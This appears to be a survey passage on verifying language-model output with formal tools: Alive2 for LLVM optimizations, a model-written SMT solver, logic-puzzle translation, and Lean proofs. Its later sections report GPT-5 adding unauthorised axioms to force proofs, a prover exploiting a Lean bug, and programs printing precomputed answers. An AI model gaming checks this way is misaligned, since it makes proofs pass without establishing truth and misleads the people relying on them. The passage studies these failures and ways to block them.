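Every checkpoint comes from the e-graph, so it is equivalent to the starting expression whichever one the model chooses. A poor choice can waste a phase or leave the problem unsolved, but it can't produce a wrong result unless one of the rules is unsound.

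Peng and colleagues tested LGuess on 320 factoring problems, such as turning x·x + x·y + x·z + y·z into (x + y)·(x + z). LGuess solved 255 of them, equality saturation without a model solved 204, and GPT-4o solved 3 when it had to write the whole chain of steps. LGuess's lead over plain equality saturation was largest on the 80 problems with at least four factors and four variables, where LGuess solved 30 and equality saturation solved 2. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a current model would probably write more valid chains, but LGuess would still check every step.

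### Compiler optimizations checked with Alive2

LLVM is a widely used compiler framework for languages such as C, C++ and Rust. It performs peephole optimizations, which replace short sequences of instructions with better ones. Developers check these with Alive2, a verifier built on Z3. Alive2 checks that for every input on which the original code is defined, the new code is also defined and gives the same result.

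This test depends on the direction of the rule. LLVM leaves integer division by zero undefined, so a compiler may replace a/a with 1, since the original code has no defined behavior when a is 0, but it may not replace 1 with a/a. An e-graph would merge the two expressions and lose the direction of the rule.

*LPO* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that takes short instruction sequences from real programs and asks a model for better versions. The tool discards proposals that don't look like an improvement and sends the rest to Alive2. If a proposal fails, the model gets one more attempt with the error message or counterexample. In one optimization the tool found, the original code took the larger of a number and 1, doubled it, and then took the larger of the result and 16. The first step is unnecessary because it changes the number only if it is 0, and the final result is then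 16 either way.

Xu and colleagues tested six models on 25 optimizations that LLVM users had previously reported as missing. Together, the models found 22, while Souper, a conventional search tool, found 15. The best single model, a version of Gemini 2.0, found 21 over five rounds but averaged 15.6 per round. LPO also led to 62 new reports over eleven months. By the time of the paper, LLVM's developers had confirmed 28 of these and fixed another 13.

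Alive2 had verified all of the reported optimizations, but three were marked "won't fix". One was already handled by a later stage of the compiler, one would have blocked more valuable optimizations, and one was too specific to be worth adding. The accepted ones made little difference to speed. In the patches that Xu and colleagues timed, every change was within 2%, which could be measurement noise. The work also uncovered a bug in Alive2.

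An optimization verified for one piece of code still has to be generalized into a rule. For example, LLVM could replace ((x ⊕ 173) & 94) ⊕ 57 with (x & 94) ⊕ 53, where ⊕ is bitwise XOR and & is bitwise AND. The general rule replaces ((x ⊕ A) & B) ⊕ C with (x & B) ⊕ D when D = (A & B) ⊕ C. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Generalizing Peephole Optimizations*, Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models write such rules and conditions and checked them with Alive2. Their system generalized 90 of 102 optimizations. Hydra, an earlier search tool, could attempt 81 of these and generalized 35, while the new system generalized 74 of those 81.

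When a model also writes the condition for a rule, the rule can pass because the condition assumes too much. Mukherjee and Regehr (2025) call one example the "Monkey's Paw" in *Iago*, a talk about another tool of this kind. The rule replaces the test "(x & ~y) = 0" with the simpler test "x = y". The two tests are not equivalent, since the first is also true for x = 0 and y = 1. But the rule applies only when x equals y, and then both tests are true. The rule is sound but almost worthless, because the compiler must already know the answer to use it. An overly narrow precondition in a program specification can hide a bug, but here it only makes the compiler miss an optimization, because the compiler must establish the condition before it uses the rule.

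### A solver written by a model

All of these checks rely on solvers that people have written and tested over many years. In *LLM2SMT*, Janota and Olšák (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write an SMT solver, with no human-written code and only a light inspection of the result. The solver covers one basic theory, equality with unknown functions, in which the only assumption about a function is that equal inputs give equal outputs. It groups equal terms into classes and merges them, much as an e-graph does.

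The first version could not handle "and", "or" and "not". A later bug let the solver merge its internal symbols for true and false, the logical counterpart of merging 1 and 0, which made it report "unsat" for satisfiable formulas. The model fixed such bugs well once it had a failing example. To find more, the researchers had the model write a program that generates random formulas and compares the new solver's answers with those of an established one.

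The finished solver nearly matched the leading ones on this theory. With a limit of 180 seconds per problem, it solved 7,468 problems from a standard collection, while Z3 solved 7,500 and cvc5 solved 7,494.

A "sat" answer is easy to check because it comes with values for the variables. For the formulas x = y and y ≠ z, the solver might return x = 1, y = 1 and z = 2, and substituting these values shows that both formulas are true. Janota and Olšák had an established solver do this check automatically. If the values make every formula true, the answer is right even if the new solver has bugs.

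An "unsat" answer means that no values satisfy all the formulas. The solver has to give a proof, because there is no example to check and testing some values doesn't rule out the others. For x = y, y = z and x ≠ z, the proof is that the first two formulas imply x = z, which contradicts the third. A wrong "unsat" is more dangerous than a wrong "sat", because pipelines treat "unsat" as proof of a conclusion.

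The researchers therefore asked the model to make its solver write Lean proofs. The solver exports the formulas as axioms, states each deduction about equality as a small theorem, and combines these theorems into a contradiction. Lean's automated tactics fill in the details. Lean accepts the exported axioms without proof, and the model wrote the code that exports them.

Writing the Lean proofs was the hardest part of the project. The model had trouble judging which steps were small enough for Lean's tactics to handle and which it had to spell out. For one family of problems, the researchers had to write an example proof by hand before the model could produce working ones.

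Lean accepted the proofs for 285 of 4,169 problems, or about 7%. A tactic failed on a step in 2,244 cases, and Lean ran out of time or another resource in the remaining 1,640. None of these failures shows that an "unsat" answer was wrong, and Janota and Olšák found no erroneous proofs. But where Lean accepted no proof, the evidence for the answer comes from testing, such as the comparison on random formulas.

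## Logic problems translated into solver code

A solver can test a proposed invariant or rewrite rule because the rest of the problem is already formal. A logic puzzle starts entirely in English, so the model has to write the vocabulary, the premises and the question, and the solver uses all of them without checking them against the original puzzle.

Two systems, *Logic-LM* and *LINC*, introduced this design in 2023. In *Logic-LM*, a language model translates the problem and the question into a symbolic language, a solver works out the answer, and a final step turns the solver's output back into ordinary language. The paper guarantees the reasoning only "as long as the problem formulation is correct". *LINC* uses a theorem prover for first-order logic, the logic of "all" and "some". It has the model translate each problem several times and takes the most common answer.

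The early systems' scores are now out of date. AR-LSAT, a common test, has 230 puzzle questions from the US law school admission test, each with five options. With GPT-4, Logic-LM answered 43.0% of them correctly, while GPT-4 alone, reasoning step by step in words, answered 35.1%. *Draft-and-Prune* (Ni, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model Kimi K2.5 answered 95.7% correctly in words alone.

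Translation can also make a capable model less accurate. *Grammars of Formal Uncertainty* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared direct answers with solver answers for five models on four datasets. The solver answers were better in 4 of the 20 model-dataset pairs and worse in 15. For OpenAI's o3-mini, using the solver raised accuracy from 88.9% to 94.2% on ProofWriter, whose artificial puzzles state every fact and rule explicitly. On FOLIO, where experts wrote the problems in more natural language, it lowered accuracy from 94.5% to 50.0%.

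### The share that run and the share that are right

Researchers usually report two measures for these systems. The execution rate is the share of problems for which the model produces a program that runs. The second measure is the share of those programs that give the correct answer. If the system gives no answer when it has no program that runs, multiplying the two gives its overall accuracy.

Ni and colleagues report that when Logic-LM used GPT-4 on AR-LSAT, 32.6% of the programs ran, and 60.0% of those gave the correct answer. The solver therefore answered 19.6% of all questions correctly. The published accuracy of 43.0% also counts questions on which translation failed and GPT-4 reasoned in words instead, so more than half of the correct answers came from GPT-4 without the solver.

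The execution rate does not measure whether a program preserves the problem's meaning. Accuracy among the programs that run excludes translations that fail to run, so it can be high for a system that rarely produces an answer. It also includes correct answers that wrong translations reach by chance, which happens more often when there are only two or three options.

Getting more programs to run does not necessarily make their answers more accurate. Ni and colleagues let GPT-4o repair its programs using the error messages. Without repairs, 87.8% of the programs ran, and with up to three rounds of repair, 97.8% did. Accuracy among the programs that ran rose from 41.1% without repairs to 46.9% with two rounds, then fell to 37.3% with three. These figures seem to come from single runs over the 230 questions, so part of the change may be chance. But *Investigating the Robustness of Deductive Reasoning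 with Large Language Models* (Hoppe, Ilievski and Kalo, 2025) also found that error messages reduced syntax errors without consistently improving accuracy.

### One sentence with two readings

Ganguly and colleagues collected different formalizations that models wrote for one sentence: "Everyone who studies math or physics and works hard will succeed." It has two possible readings:

- ∀x ((Math(x) ∨ Physics(x)) ∧ WorksHard(x) → Succeeds(x))
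- ∀x (Math(x) ∨ (Physics(x) ∧ WorksHard(x)) → Succeeds(x))

Everyone has to work hard in the first reading, but only the physics students do in the second. English grammar favors the first because "or" joins two subjects of study and "and" joins two verbs. But many formal languages group "and" before "or", so a model that copies the word order without adding brackets produces the second.

| Person | First reading | Second reading |
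| --- | --- | --- |
| Studies only math, works hard | will succeed | will succeed |
| Studies only physics, works hard | will succeed | will succeed |
| Studies only math, does not work hard | nothing follows | will succeed |
| Studies only physics, does not work hard | nothing follows | nothing follows |

Suppose Maya studies math and does not work hard, and the question is whether she will succeed. Under the first reading, the solver can prove neither that she will succeed nor that she won't, so the verdict is Uncertain. Under the second, it proves that she will, so the verdict is True. Both programs run without an error message, so both count toward the execution rate. They would also give the same verdict for anyone who works hard, so a benchmark that asked only about such people would score both as correct.

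### Voting on the answer

*LINC* handles unreliable translations by taking a majority vote among sampled programs. If most of them use the first reading, the verdict on Maya is Uncertain, even if a few use the second.

Majority voting over several translations helps only if the model usually gets the translation right. If the model picks the wrong reading 30% of the time, independently in each sample, a majority of 11 samples is wrong only about 8% of the time. If it picks the wrong reading 70% of the time, the majority is wrong about 92% of the time. When every sample has the same mistake, the samples agree unanimously on a wrong translation.

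Ni and colleagues built an imitation of LINC with GPT-4o because the released code did not cover AR-LSAT. Taking a majority vote over ten samples, instead of using one, raised accuracy from 98.9% to 100% on ProofWriter and from 38.2% to 44.7% on AR-LSAT. With twenty samples, accuracy on AR-LSAT was 44.6%, because voting could not correct errors that most samples shared.

### Testing each premise on small cases

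A wrong premise may be easier to spot in a concrete case than in the general rule. *Instantiation-based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks using Language Models and Logical Solvers* (Raza and Milic-Frayling, 2025) applies this idea in a method called Semantic Self-Verification. For each premise in the program, the model writes one example that fits it and one that violates it, then translates both into solver code. The solver then checks that the premise is compatible with the first example and incompatible with the second.

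One AR-LSAT puzzle concerns six technicians who repair radios, televisions and VCRs. Under one premise, Stacy does not repair any type of machine that Yolanda repairs. A wrong translation requires only that there is some type of machine they do not both repair. The system tests the translation with an example that violates the premise, in which both of them repair televisions. The wrong translation allows this example because radios could be the type they do not share, so the test fails. The system then sends the failed example to the model, which tries to fix the program. The system marks an answer as verified only if all the examples pass, the program returns a single answer, and none of the premises is trivially true.

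With GPT-4, the method verified between 21.7% of the answers (on AR-LSAT) and 75.2% (on ProofWriter).

| Dataset | Overall accuracy | Share verified | Verified answers that match the original key |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AR-LSAT | 71.3% | 21.7% | 94.0% |
| FOLIO | 80.9% | 25.0% | 98.0% |
| LogicalDeduction | 89.7% | 43.7% | 100% |
| PrOntoQA | 100% | 66.0% | 100% |
| ProofWriter | 98.0% | 75.2% | 98.7% |

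Raza and Milic-Frayling attribute every mismatch to a wrong answer key and report that 100% of the verified answers are correct. This is plausible because they checked the AR-LSAT cases against the original exam answers, and Ni and colleagues separately found eight wrong labels in the same test set. But there are only about 50 verified AR-LSAT answers, so even if all of them are correct, the true error rate could be as high as about 6%. About 65% of the other 180 answers matched the key, so the "verified" mark separates reliable answers from doubtful ones.

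The test may still miss the wrong reading of the sentence about hard work. Both readings pass if the fitting example is a math student who works hard and succeeds, and the violating one is a physics student who works hard and fails. An example of a math student who neither works hard nor succeeds would expose the wrong reading, which rules this student out. The model might never write that example, because it writes only one of each kind per premise.

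The weaker GPT-3.5 produced five wrong answers that passed verification:

- In two cases the examples were insufficient. In one of these, the program treated "nice" and "kind" as the same property, and no example described someone who was nice but not kind.
- In two cases the program contained a superfluous premise.
- In one case the model translated "Fiona is quiet" as "Fiona is not quiet" in both the program and the example, so the solver found them consistent.

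The Fiona case is rare in these results, but more examples would not reliably prevent it, because the same model writes both the premise and the test. The method also takes its list of premises from the program, so it cannot test a premise that the model leaves out. If the model invents a premise, as can also happen when a model writes axioms in Lean, the examples will probably be consistent with it.

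### Measuring how much the samples vary

Ganguly and colleagues looked for a warning sign in the sampled programs themselves. Solver code follows a grammar, whose rules determine, for example, that an expression can be a variable or an operation on smaller expressions. The researchers sampled several programs, counted how often the model used each grammar rule, and calculated the entropy of its choices:

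H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is each rule's share of the choices. The entropy is 0 if the model always uses the same rule at a given kind of choice, and 1 bit if it splits evenly between two rules. The grammar entropy is the average over all kinds of choices, and the hope is that it is higher for wrong programs.

The usual score for such a signal is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong output gets a higher value than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. On ProofWriter, grammar entropy scored 0.93 for o3-mini but only 0.54 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. On StrategyQA, a set of general knowledge questions, it scored 0.74 for o3-mini and 0.71 for DeepSeek-V3.

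The 0.93 is weak evidence because the paper's results for that test are consistent with only one wrong answer among 94, so the score mostly reflects where that answer ranked. Flash Lite's low score is based on far more errors, since it got about a quarter of the ProofWriter problems wrong with the solver. Combining many signals in a small trained model worked better, with scores of 0.76 to 0.79 on the three tests other than o3-mini's on ProofWriter.

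Grammar entropy also can't distinguish the two readings of the sentence about hard work. Both contain one "and", one "or" and the same four properties, only nested differently, so their counts of grammar rules are identical. The samples could split evenly between the two readings without changing the entropy. Comparing the solver's verdicts, which the researchers also tried, would reveal the split for a question about Maya, but not for one about a student who works hard. Testing the formulas for equivalence, as Amazon's service does, would reveal it for any question, but no comparison of samples can reveal a mistake they all share.

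### Drafting plans and discarding bad programs

Voting stalls on AR-LSAT partly because many of the sampled programs give answers that cannot be right. An exam question has exactly one correct option, but some programs rule out all five and others allow several. Draft-and-Prune discards both kinds before the vote. It works as follows:

1. The model drafts a plan in ordinary language, which lists the people and things in the puzzle, their possible values, and how to express each premise.
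2. It writes a program from the plan and gets up to two rounds of repair if the program fails to run.
3. The solver finds which options the program allows, and the system discards the program unless it allows exactly one.
4. After 20 independent attempts, the most common answer among the remaining programs wins.

The system samples plans with some randomness but always picks the most likely code for a given plan. This produces different interpretations of the puzzle without adding many syntax errors. For the sentence about hard work, one plan might apply "works hard" to everyone and another only to the physics students.

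With 20 attempts and no programs discarded, GPT-4 answered 45.1% of AR-LSAT questions correctly. Discarding the bad programs raised this to 78.4%. GPT-4o reached 78.0% with the same method, although only 39% of its individual programs gave the right answer. The method used about 125,000 tokens per question with GPT-4o. A vote among 20 answers in words used about 40,000 and was right 38.4% of the time. Newer models gain less from the method. DeepSeek-R1 improved from 83.0% in words to 93.8%, while Kimi K2.5 stayed at about 95%.

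In one breakdown of GPT-4's results, the system failed to answer 51 of 230 questions correctly. For 19 of these, no program survived, so the system gave no answer. For 16, a correct program survived but lost the vote, and for the other 16, every surviving program gave a wrong answer. The system therefore got 32 (about 15%) of the 211 questions it answered wrong. Some of these may be errors in the answer key, since the breakdown appears to use the uncorrected test set.

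Discarding programs in this way relies on the exam format, in which each question has exactly one correct answer. Elsewhere, a question may have several correct answers or none, and the system would then discard faithful programs. The step also doesn't help with the question about Maya, because each reading gives exactly one verdict, Uncertain or True, so the system keeps both programs. On ProofWriter, which uses the same kinds of verdict, accuracy was 98.3% with or without the step, though that left little room for improvement.

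### How the output format changes the errors

The formal language a model writes in also affects its mistakes. In *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (October 2026), Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues compared five formats for constraints built from true-or-false variables. They supplied the variables, so the models only had to express the constraints. They tested only models with openly available weights.

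The most basic format is DIMACS, the standard input for solvers of this kind. It replaces each variable with a number and uses a minus sign for "not". Each line lists alternatives, at least one of which must be true. One of their examples is "if the light is green and the road is clear, the car moves forward". With the variables numbered 1, 2 and 3 in that order, the line is

−1 −2 3 0

where the 0 marks the end. If a model forgets the second minus sign, the line means "if the light is green and the road is not clear, the car moves forward", but it is still valid DIMACS. The other formats use names and operators such as "implies". One is a formula in plain text, and three are Python libraries called PySAT, CPMpy and SymPy.

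The researchers scored each generated formula by comparing the combinations of values it allows with those the reference allows. Precision is the share of the generated formula's combinations that the reference also allows, recall is the share of the reference's combinations that the generated formula also allows, and F1 combines the two. The table gives averages for 1,041 puzzles from an existing benchmark, SATBench, and for 18 tasks in the new benchmark, which include sudoku and traffic scenes.

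| Format | Syntax errors, SATBench | F1, SATBench | Syntax errors, new benchmark | F1, new benchmark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DIMACS | 0.4% | 0.70 | 20.5% | 0.36 |
| Plain text | 1.0% | 0.92 | 31.8% | 0.33 |
| PySAT | 7.0% | 0.87 | 31.1% | 0.45 |
| CPMpy | 9.4% | 0.88 | 30.3% | 0.58 |
| SymPy | 4.9% | 0.88 | 30.8% | 0.55 |

DIMACS had the fewest syntax errors on both benchmarks, but its F1 was the lowest on SATBench and nearly the lowest on the new one. A team that chose a format by execution rate would pick DIMACS and get more formulas that run but mean the wrong thing. A stricter format turns some mistakes into error messages, which the system can detect.

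A translation can also have a high F1 and still give a wrong answer. In the sentence about hard work, there are 16 possible combinations of studying math, studying physics, working hard and succeeding for each student. The first reading allows 13 of them, and the second allows 11 of those 13. If the second is scored as a translation of the first, it has perfect precision, a recall of 11/13 and an F1 of 0.92, but it gives the wrong verdict on Maya.

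In general, the generated formulas were too permissive more often than too strict. More detailed descriptions of the constraints raised the average F1 on the new benchmark from 0.33 to 0.46. The best model there, gpt-oss-120b, wrote formulas equivalent to the reference for 16 of the 18 tasks when it used CPMpy, had a detailed description and reasoned step by step.

### Irrelevant and counterfactual premises

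Benchmark puzzles usually contain only the information needed to solve them. Hoppe and colleagues added irrelevant sentences to the start of short logic problems and tested seven models from 2024, including GPT-4o-mini. Some came from Wikipedia, and others were simple logical statements, such as "All dresses are clothes", or truisms, such as "True is not false".

With the irrelevant sentences added, the average accuracy of models that answered in words stayed between 73% and 74%, while the average accuracy of translation into logic fell by 4 to 11 points. The Wikipedia sentences reduced accuracy the least, apparently because the models didn't try to formalize them. The logical statements and truisms look like premises, so the models translated them too, often with syntax errors. The three weakest models produced valid code for at most 37% of the problems with added sentences. Hoppe and colleagues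 replaced each failed translation with a random guess, which is right about half the time, so translation failed more often than the drop in accuracy suggests.

Hoppe and colleagues also negated premises so that they contradicted common knowledge, for example by stating that men are not mortal. This reversed the correct answer. Accuracy fell by 12 to 13 points on average, both when models answered in words and when they translated the problem into code. The solver uses only the premises it is given, so the translation must have been at fault. The programs ran about as often as before, which suggests that the models made more errors of meaning, such as mishandling the added "not". Hoppe and colleagues suggest that the models may rely on prior knowledge over the stated premises or may have memorized the answers.

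Notation also mattered here. GPT-4o-mini lost 20 points when it wrote standard logical symbols but 12 when it wrote TPTP, a language for theorem provers, even though it made at least as many syntax errors in TPTP.

If prior knowledge causes these mistakes, they are likely to recur across samples. Prior knowledge that men are mortal may lead a model to drop the "not" every time it translates the premise, and again when it writes an example to test the translation.

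## GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 writing axioms and proofs in Lean

A model that writes the proof itself, instead of leaving it to a solver, can choose premises that make the proof easy. Suppose a model has to prove in Lean that Ann may vote, but the club's bylaws don't settle the question. It could add one line to its translation of the bylaws:

axiom h : MayVote Ann

The proof then consists of citing h, and Lean accepts it because Lean cannot distinguish h from the axioms that translate real bylaws.

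Kim and colleagues use the term "formalization gaming" for when a model exploits the gap between valid proofs and faithful translations. They tested two models from 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and found no systematic gaming when the models wrote the axioms and proof together. When they split the work into two stages, GPT-5 often added axioms that made the proof succeed. DeepSeek-R1 didn't, but it made translation mistakes that the researchers' checks could not detect.

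### The problems and the prompts

The 303 problems were in ordinary English. FOLIO supplied 203 of them, and the correct answer was True for 72, False for 62 and Uncertain for 69. The other 100 came from Multi-LogiEval, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning. Uncertain is never the correct answer to a Multi-LogiEval question, but the models could still give it if they found no proof.

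In the single-pass conditions, the model wrote the axioms, the theorem and the proof in one response. There were three versions of the prompt:

- Free answer: the prompt leaves the verdict open, and the model may answer Uncertain.
- Assigned answer: the prompt names an answer, and the model tries to prove it or reports failure. The researchers ran every problem in both directions, once toward True and once toward False.
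- Assigned answer with a hint: the prompt adds that the problem is particularly challenging and that a literal translation of the premises may not be enough to prove the conclusion.

The hint comes close to inviting the model to bend the translation.

The two-stage pipeline was meant to prevent this by settling the axioms before the proof began. In Stage 1, the model translated the premises and the conclusion into Lean, with the placeholder "sorry" in place of a proof. The prompt told it not to predict the answer. In Stage 2, the model had to replace the placeholder in this file with a proof, without changing the axioms or the theorem. Because it returned the whole file, nothing but the instruction stopped it from changing the axioms, and the researchers could see whether it complied.

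Kim and colleagues ran each condition three times. Within a run, the model had up to three attempts to produce code that compiled.

### Three warning signs

A program cannot easily compare the axioms with a reference translation, because each model invents its own predicates. Kim and colleagues therefore looked for three signs of trouble:

- A wrong definite answer. If the correct answer is Uncertain and the model proves True, its axioms probably say more than the premises do.
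- Proofs of both a claim and its negation. Consistent premises cannot support both, so one of the two formalizations must be wrong.
- Axioms that differ between Stage 1 and Stage 2.

An unfaithful formalization can avoid all three when the model mistranslates a premise in Stage 1, keeps the mistake in Stage 2 and arrives at the right answer. The study therefore can't establish what share of the correct answers came from unfaithful axioms.

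Claude Opus 4.5 judged whether the suspicious formalizations were faithful and sorted the errors by type. When the researchers checked 50 cases by hand, they found six in which Claude had missed an error, such as one predicate substituted for another. Claude had also rejected some formulas that differed from the expected ones only in how they were written. The counts of unfaithful outputs below could therefore be too high or too low.

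### What happened in a single pass

Between 87% and 99% of the single-pass outputs compiled, and between 94% and 98% of the definite answers were right. When the prompt assigned the wrong answer, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 usually reported failure instead of contriving a proof of it.

| Condition | Wrong definite answers | Judged unfaithful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Free answer | 35 | 4 |
| Assigned answer | 40 | 8 |
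| Assigned answer with a hint | 49 | 17 |

Most of the wrong answers came from formalizations that the judge considered faithful, even though a valid proof from faithful axioms should give the right answer. The study has examples of all four possible explanations: a wrong answer key, an ambiguous question, contradictory premises, and an error that the judge missed.

The hint seems to have had some effect. Wrong answers from unfaithful formalizations rose from 8 to 17, while those from faithful ones stayed at 32. The increase was largest on problems whose correct answer is Uncertain, where a model can reach a definite answer only by going beyond the premises. With counts this small, the difference could still be due to chance, but it is a reason to limit the finding of "no systematic gaming" to mild pressure. Kim and colleagues note that they did not try stronger adversarial prompts.

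Of the 29 unfaithful formalizations in the table, 11 added a piece of common knowledge that the premises did not state. Another 4 confused "all" with "some", 3 contained an invented fact, and only 2 assumed the conclusion outright. Adding common knowledge is the mildest of these errors, since people routinely do it when they read an argument.

GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 were not rewarded for accepted proofs in this test, so their good behavior is weak evidence that a model trained to produce proofs Lean accepts would also behave well. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) found that at least three proofs claimed by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained by reinforcement learning to write Lean proofs, relied on a bug in Lean. The paper predicts that such provers will exploit any loophole that increases their reward.

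### Proofs of both sides

Kim and colleagues found 60 combinations of model, problem and prompt in which the model proved a claim in one run and its negation in another. Faults in FOLIO explain nearly half of them. Seven problems have contradictory premises. In one, a premise states that James works in the lab, and another states that he neither works in the lab nor has a part-time job. A faithful translation keeps the contradiction, so a model can prove both the claim and its negation. Excluding the seven problems removed 28 combinations, the number expected if both models proved both sides of all seven under both prompts.

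The answer key for an eighth problem is disputed. According to the problem's premises, Beijing is in Northern China, and the question is whether it is in Southern China. The key's answer is Uncertain, but Kim and colleagues argue that it should be False. Unless another premise rules out overlap between the two regions, their correction also depends on the common knowledge that they don't overlap, and the judge would count that as a fabrication if a model wrote it as an axiom.

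Of the remaining 32 combinations, 28 came from Multi-LogiEval, where some questions have two readings. One question asks, "Alex got sunburnt, then was the weather sunny?", after premises that establish that the weather was sunny and that Alex did not get sunburnt. The claim is true if it means "if Alex got sunburnt, the weather was sunny", because the weather was sunny regardless. The answer key instead reads it as "Alex got sunburnt and the weather was sunny", which is false, but a model that proves the first reading has not cheated.

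The judge found every proof of the wrong side unfaithful in the four remaining FOLIO problems, all of which involved GPT-5 with the hint. These are the clearest signs of gaming in the single-pass test, but four problems are too few to estimate how common gaming is.

### Added axioms in the second stage

In the two-stage pipeline, GPT-5 added axioms during Stage 2 in 107 cases, although the prompt told it not to modify the existing axioms. Kim and colleagues classified 105 of these changes.

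| Change in Stage 2 | FOLIO | Multi-LogiEval | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assumed the conclusion | 44 | 15 | 59 |
| Added common knowledge | 10 | 7 | 17 |
| Added an invented fact | 7 | 6 | 13 |
| Added a contradiction | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Mistranslated a premise | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Remained faithful | 0 | 2 | 2 |

More than half of the changes were as crude as "axiom h : MayVote Ann". An added contradiction is just as effective.

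The prompts may account for part of the contrast with the single-pass results. The single-pass prompt included a worked example in which the model fails to find a proof and says so. The Stage 2 prompt had only an example of a successful proof, and it required complete code with a valid proof before the answer. For 131 of the 203 FOLIO problems, the correct answer is False or Uncertain, so faithful axioms normally allow no proof of the stated conclusion. The model could still answer Uncertain at the end, but the prompt didn't show what code to write in that case. The model may sometimes have added an axiom to produce the required proof.

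A different prompt could test this. The prompt in *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) also forbids new axioms, but it tells the model to leave a proof open if the honest statement is too hard to prove. It includes the line "a faithful sorry is worth more than a dishonest theorem". If GPT-5 stopped adding axioms under a similar instruction, the Stage 2 prompt would be mainly at fault, rather than the separation of the stages.

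DeepSeek-R1 had the same Stage 2 prompt and did not change the axioms, so the prompt can't be the whole explanation. But DeepSeek-R1's Stage 1 translations already contained errors, and comparing the stages can't reveal an error that appears in both.

### Case 177: medals in Tokyo

One FOLIO problem shows both kinds of failure. A premise states that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo. The conclusion is that the United States won the most medals in the last summer Olympic games. The correct answer is True, but the premise is about a place and the conclusion is about an event. A proof needs a bridging rule to connect the two:

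∀c ∀e ∀p (HeldIn(e, p) ∧ WonAt(c, p) → WonAt(c, e)),

or "if an event took place somewhere, and a country won the most medals there, the country won the most medals at that event".

| | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-R1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Premise in Stage 1 | WonMostMedalsInLocation US Tokyo | wonMostMedals US lastOlympic |
| Conclusion in Stage 1 | WonMostMedalsInEvent US LastOlympics | wonMostMedals US lastOlympic |
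| Change in Stage 2 | adds the conclusion as an axiom | none |
| Final answer | Uncertain | True |

GPT-5 translated the premise faithfully, as a statement about a place. In Stage 2 it could not get from the place to the event. It added the conclusion itself as an axiom instead of the bridging rule, which would at least have been a reasonable assumption. Lean accepted the proof, but GPT-5 answered Uncertain because it identified the added axiom as illegitimate.

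DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as a statement about the event, so the premise and the conclusion became the same formula and the proof was trivial. None of the three warning signs appeared: the answer was right, the axioms stayed the same, and there was no proof of the opposite. The language-model judge also missed the problem.

DeepSeek-R1 changed "in Tokyo" to "at the Tokyo games" while translating the problem, so Lean could not check the step from place to event, which was the only reasoning the problem required. One could defend the translation because a reader who knows where the games took place would understand the phrase the same way. But Tokyo also hosted the 1964 games, so the rule bridging place and event would let the same premise prove that the United States won the most medals in 1964.

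Accuracy scoring marks DeepSeek-R1 right on this problem and GPT-5 wrong. But GPT-5's faithful translation and final answer give a reader a better idea of what the formal premises support. GPT-5's fabricated axiom is also easy to find, because it appears in the second file but not the first.

### Why separating the stages lowered accuracy

GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 both made more errors with two stages than in a single pass with a free answer. The approximate error rates below combine the rates that Kim and colleagues report for first, second and third attempts, and cover only outputs that compiled. An answer of Uncertain counts as an error if the correct answer is definite.

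| Model and dataset | Errors, single pass | Errors, two stages | Same answer in all three runs, single pass | Same answer in all three runs, two stages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5, FOLIO | 15% | 30% | 93.6% | 71.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1, FOLIO | 13% | 24% | 92.1% | 68.3% |
| GPT-5, Multi-LogiEval | 28% | 41% | 82.0% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1, Multi-LogiEval | 29% | 34% | 83.0% | 64.6% |

The number of outputs that compiled also fell. For GPT-5 on FOLIO, the average dropped from 198 of 203 problems per run to 164. Nearly all Stage 1 files compiled on the first attempt, so most of the difficulty came in Stage 2.

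A model that writes everything in one pass can work out the argument first, then choose predicates that fit together, and it can revise an axiom when the proof gets stuck. In Stage 1, the model chooses its predicates without working out a proof, and it must keep them in Stage 2. Kim and colleagues suggest that this may itself cause unfaithfulness, because the model in Stage 2 tries to compensate for a translation that doesn't support a proof. GPT-5's handling of the Olympic medals fits this explanation well.

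The translations also varied more from run to run. A model translated "Someone either advertises cleverly or offers discounts" as a claim about at least one person in one run and as a claim about everyone in another. The second version is much stronger and can support proofs that the first cannot, so the answer depended on which version Stage 1 produced.

The single-pass results look better partly because solving the problem helps the model translate it. But if the model decides on the answer first, it may build the formalization around that answer, in which case the formalization no longer tests it. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,000 outputs from three other reasoning models on scheduling, logic-grid and planning problems. The models were instructed to write a program and leave the solving to it, but in 85%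 of the reasoning traces (the text a model writes before its program), the model did at least some of the solving itself.

Usually this was harmless, because the program recomputed the answer from the constraints. But 163 of the 1,791 programs that ran (9%) took at least part of the answer from the trace, and 47 just printed it. When the trace's answer was wrong, none of the 19 programs that printed it and could be checked gave a correct result, while 32% of the programs that searched independently did. All the programs that printed a correct answer from the trace passed the usual output test. DeepSeek-R1's medal translation has the same weakness, because its formal part does not check the conclusion the model had already reached.

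Amonkar and colleagues also separated translation from solving without losing accuracy. They replaced the values in each problem with placeholders and gave the program the real values only when it ran. This kept the model from solving the problem in advance and removed 97% of the solving from its traces. The method works for scheduling because the vocabulary is obvious and only the numbers matter. In a FOLIO problem, the hard part is choosing predicates that connect the premises. A model that translated each premise without seeing the others could not have written the Olympic conclusion into the premise, but it would probably have produced even more mismatched predicates.

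### Locking the axioms

Fabricated axioms are easy to stop in ordinary mathematics, where a finished proof should depend only on Lean's standard axioms. The pipeline in *MathlibLemma* (2026), for example, rejects any proof file in which the model declares its own axiom. *OEIS Open* (2026), a test on conjectures about integer sequences, accepts only proofs that use no axioms outside a list of three.

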